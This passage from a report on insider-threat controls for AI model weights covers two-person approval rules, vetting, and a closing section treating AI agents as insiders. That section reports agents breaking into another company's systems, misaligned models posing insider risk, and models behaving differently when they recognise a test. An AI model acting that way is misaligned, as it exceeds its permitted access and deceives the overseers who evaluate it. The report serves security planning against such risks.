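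The benefit of a second approval depends on whether the two people are independent. A foreign service that has recruited one custodian may look for another, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it. Ding's colleague apparently scanned a badge for him without asking enough questions. A company can make these failures less likely by choosing the second approver at random and requiring a written reason for each transfer. However, two compromised custodians may not know about each other, in which case the table overstates the danger.

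Experience elsewhere supports two-person rules, though it does not show how often they work. In 2014 somebody wrecked a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium by draining its oil. Investigators suspected an insider but did not publicly identify one, and the operator stopped letting staff enter some areas alone. The National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden's leak. Such a rule can prevent one administrator from copying a large archive, but it does not stop an analyst from repeating a report from memory.

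Algorithmic secrets are more like the analyst's report. A company can limit who learns a new training method, but it can't have a second person approve what those researchers say outside work. Vetting, training and a safe way to report recruitment attempts therefore matter more for these researchers than for engineers who can only use the weights through a controlled system. Vetting also remains important for the administrators who control membership of the group of 20, because one of them could add an accomplice or turn off the approval rule.

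### AI agents as insiders

AI agents increasingly have the same access as employees, but they have no past jobs, debts or relatives for an investigator to examine. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended could pose the same risks as a human insider, and that government insider programmes do not yet cover such models. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, add that outsiders could subvert an AI system much as they recruit a person. In July 2026, Mint reports, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The first SL5 draft counts misaligned models as insiders but contains no measures specifically for them. Apollo Research recommends testing models before deployment and continuing to evaluate and monitor them afterwards. Testing is the nearest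 thing to a background investigation, and a developer can repeat it thousands of times, though a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The developer can also log everything an agent does and withdraw its access without ending anyone's career. Two copies of the same model should not count as two people when a transfer of weights needs two approvals, because a flaw in one is probably in the other.
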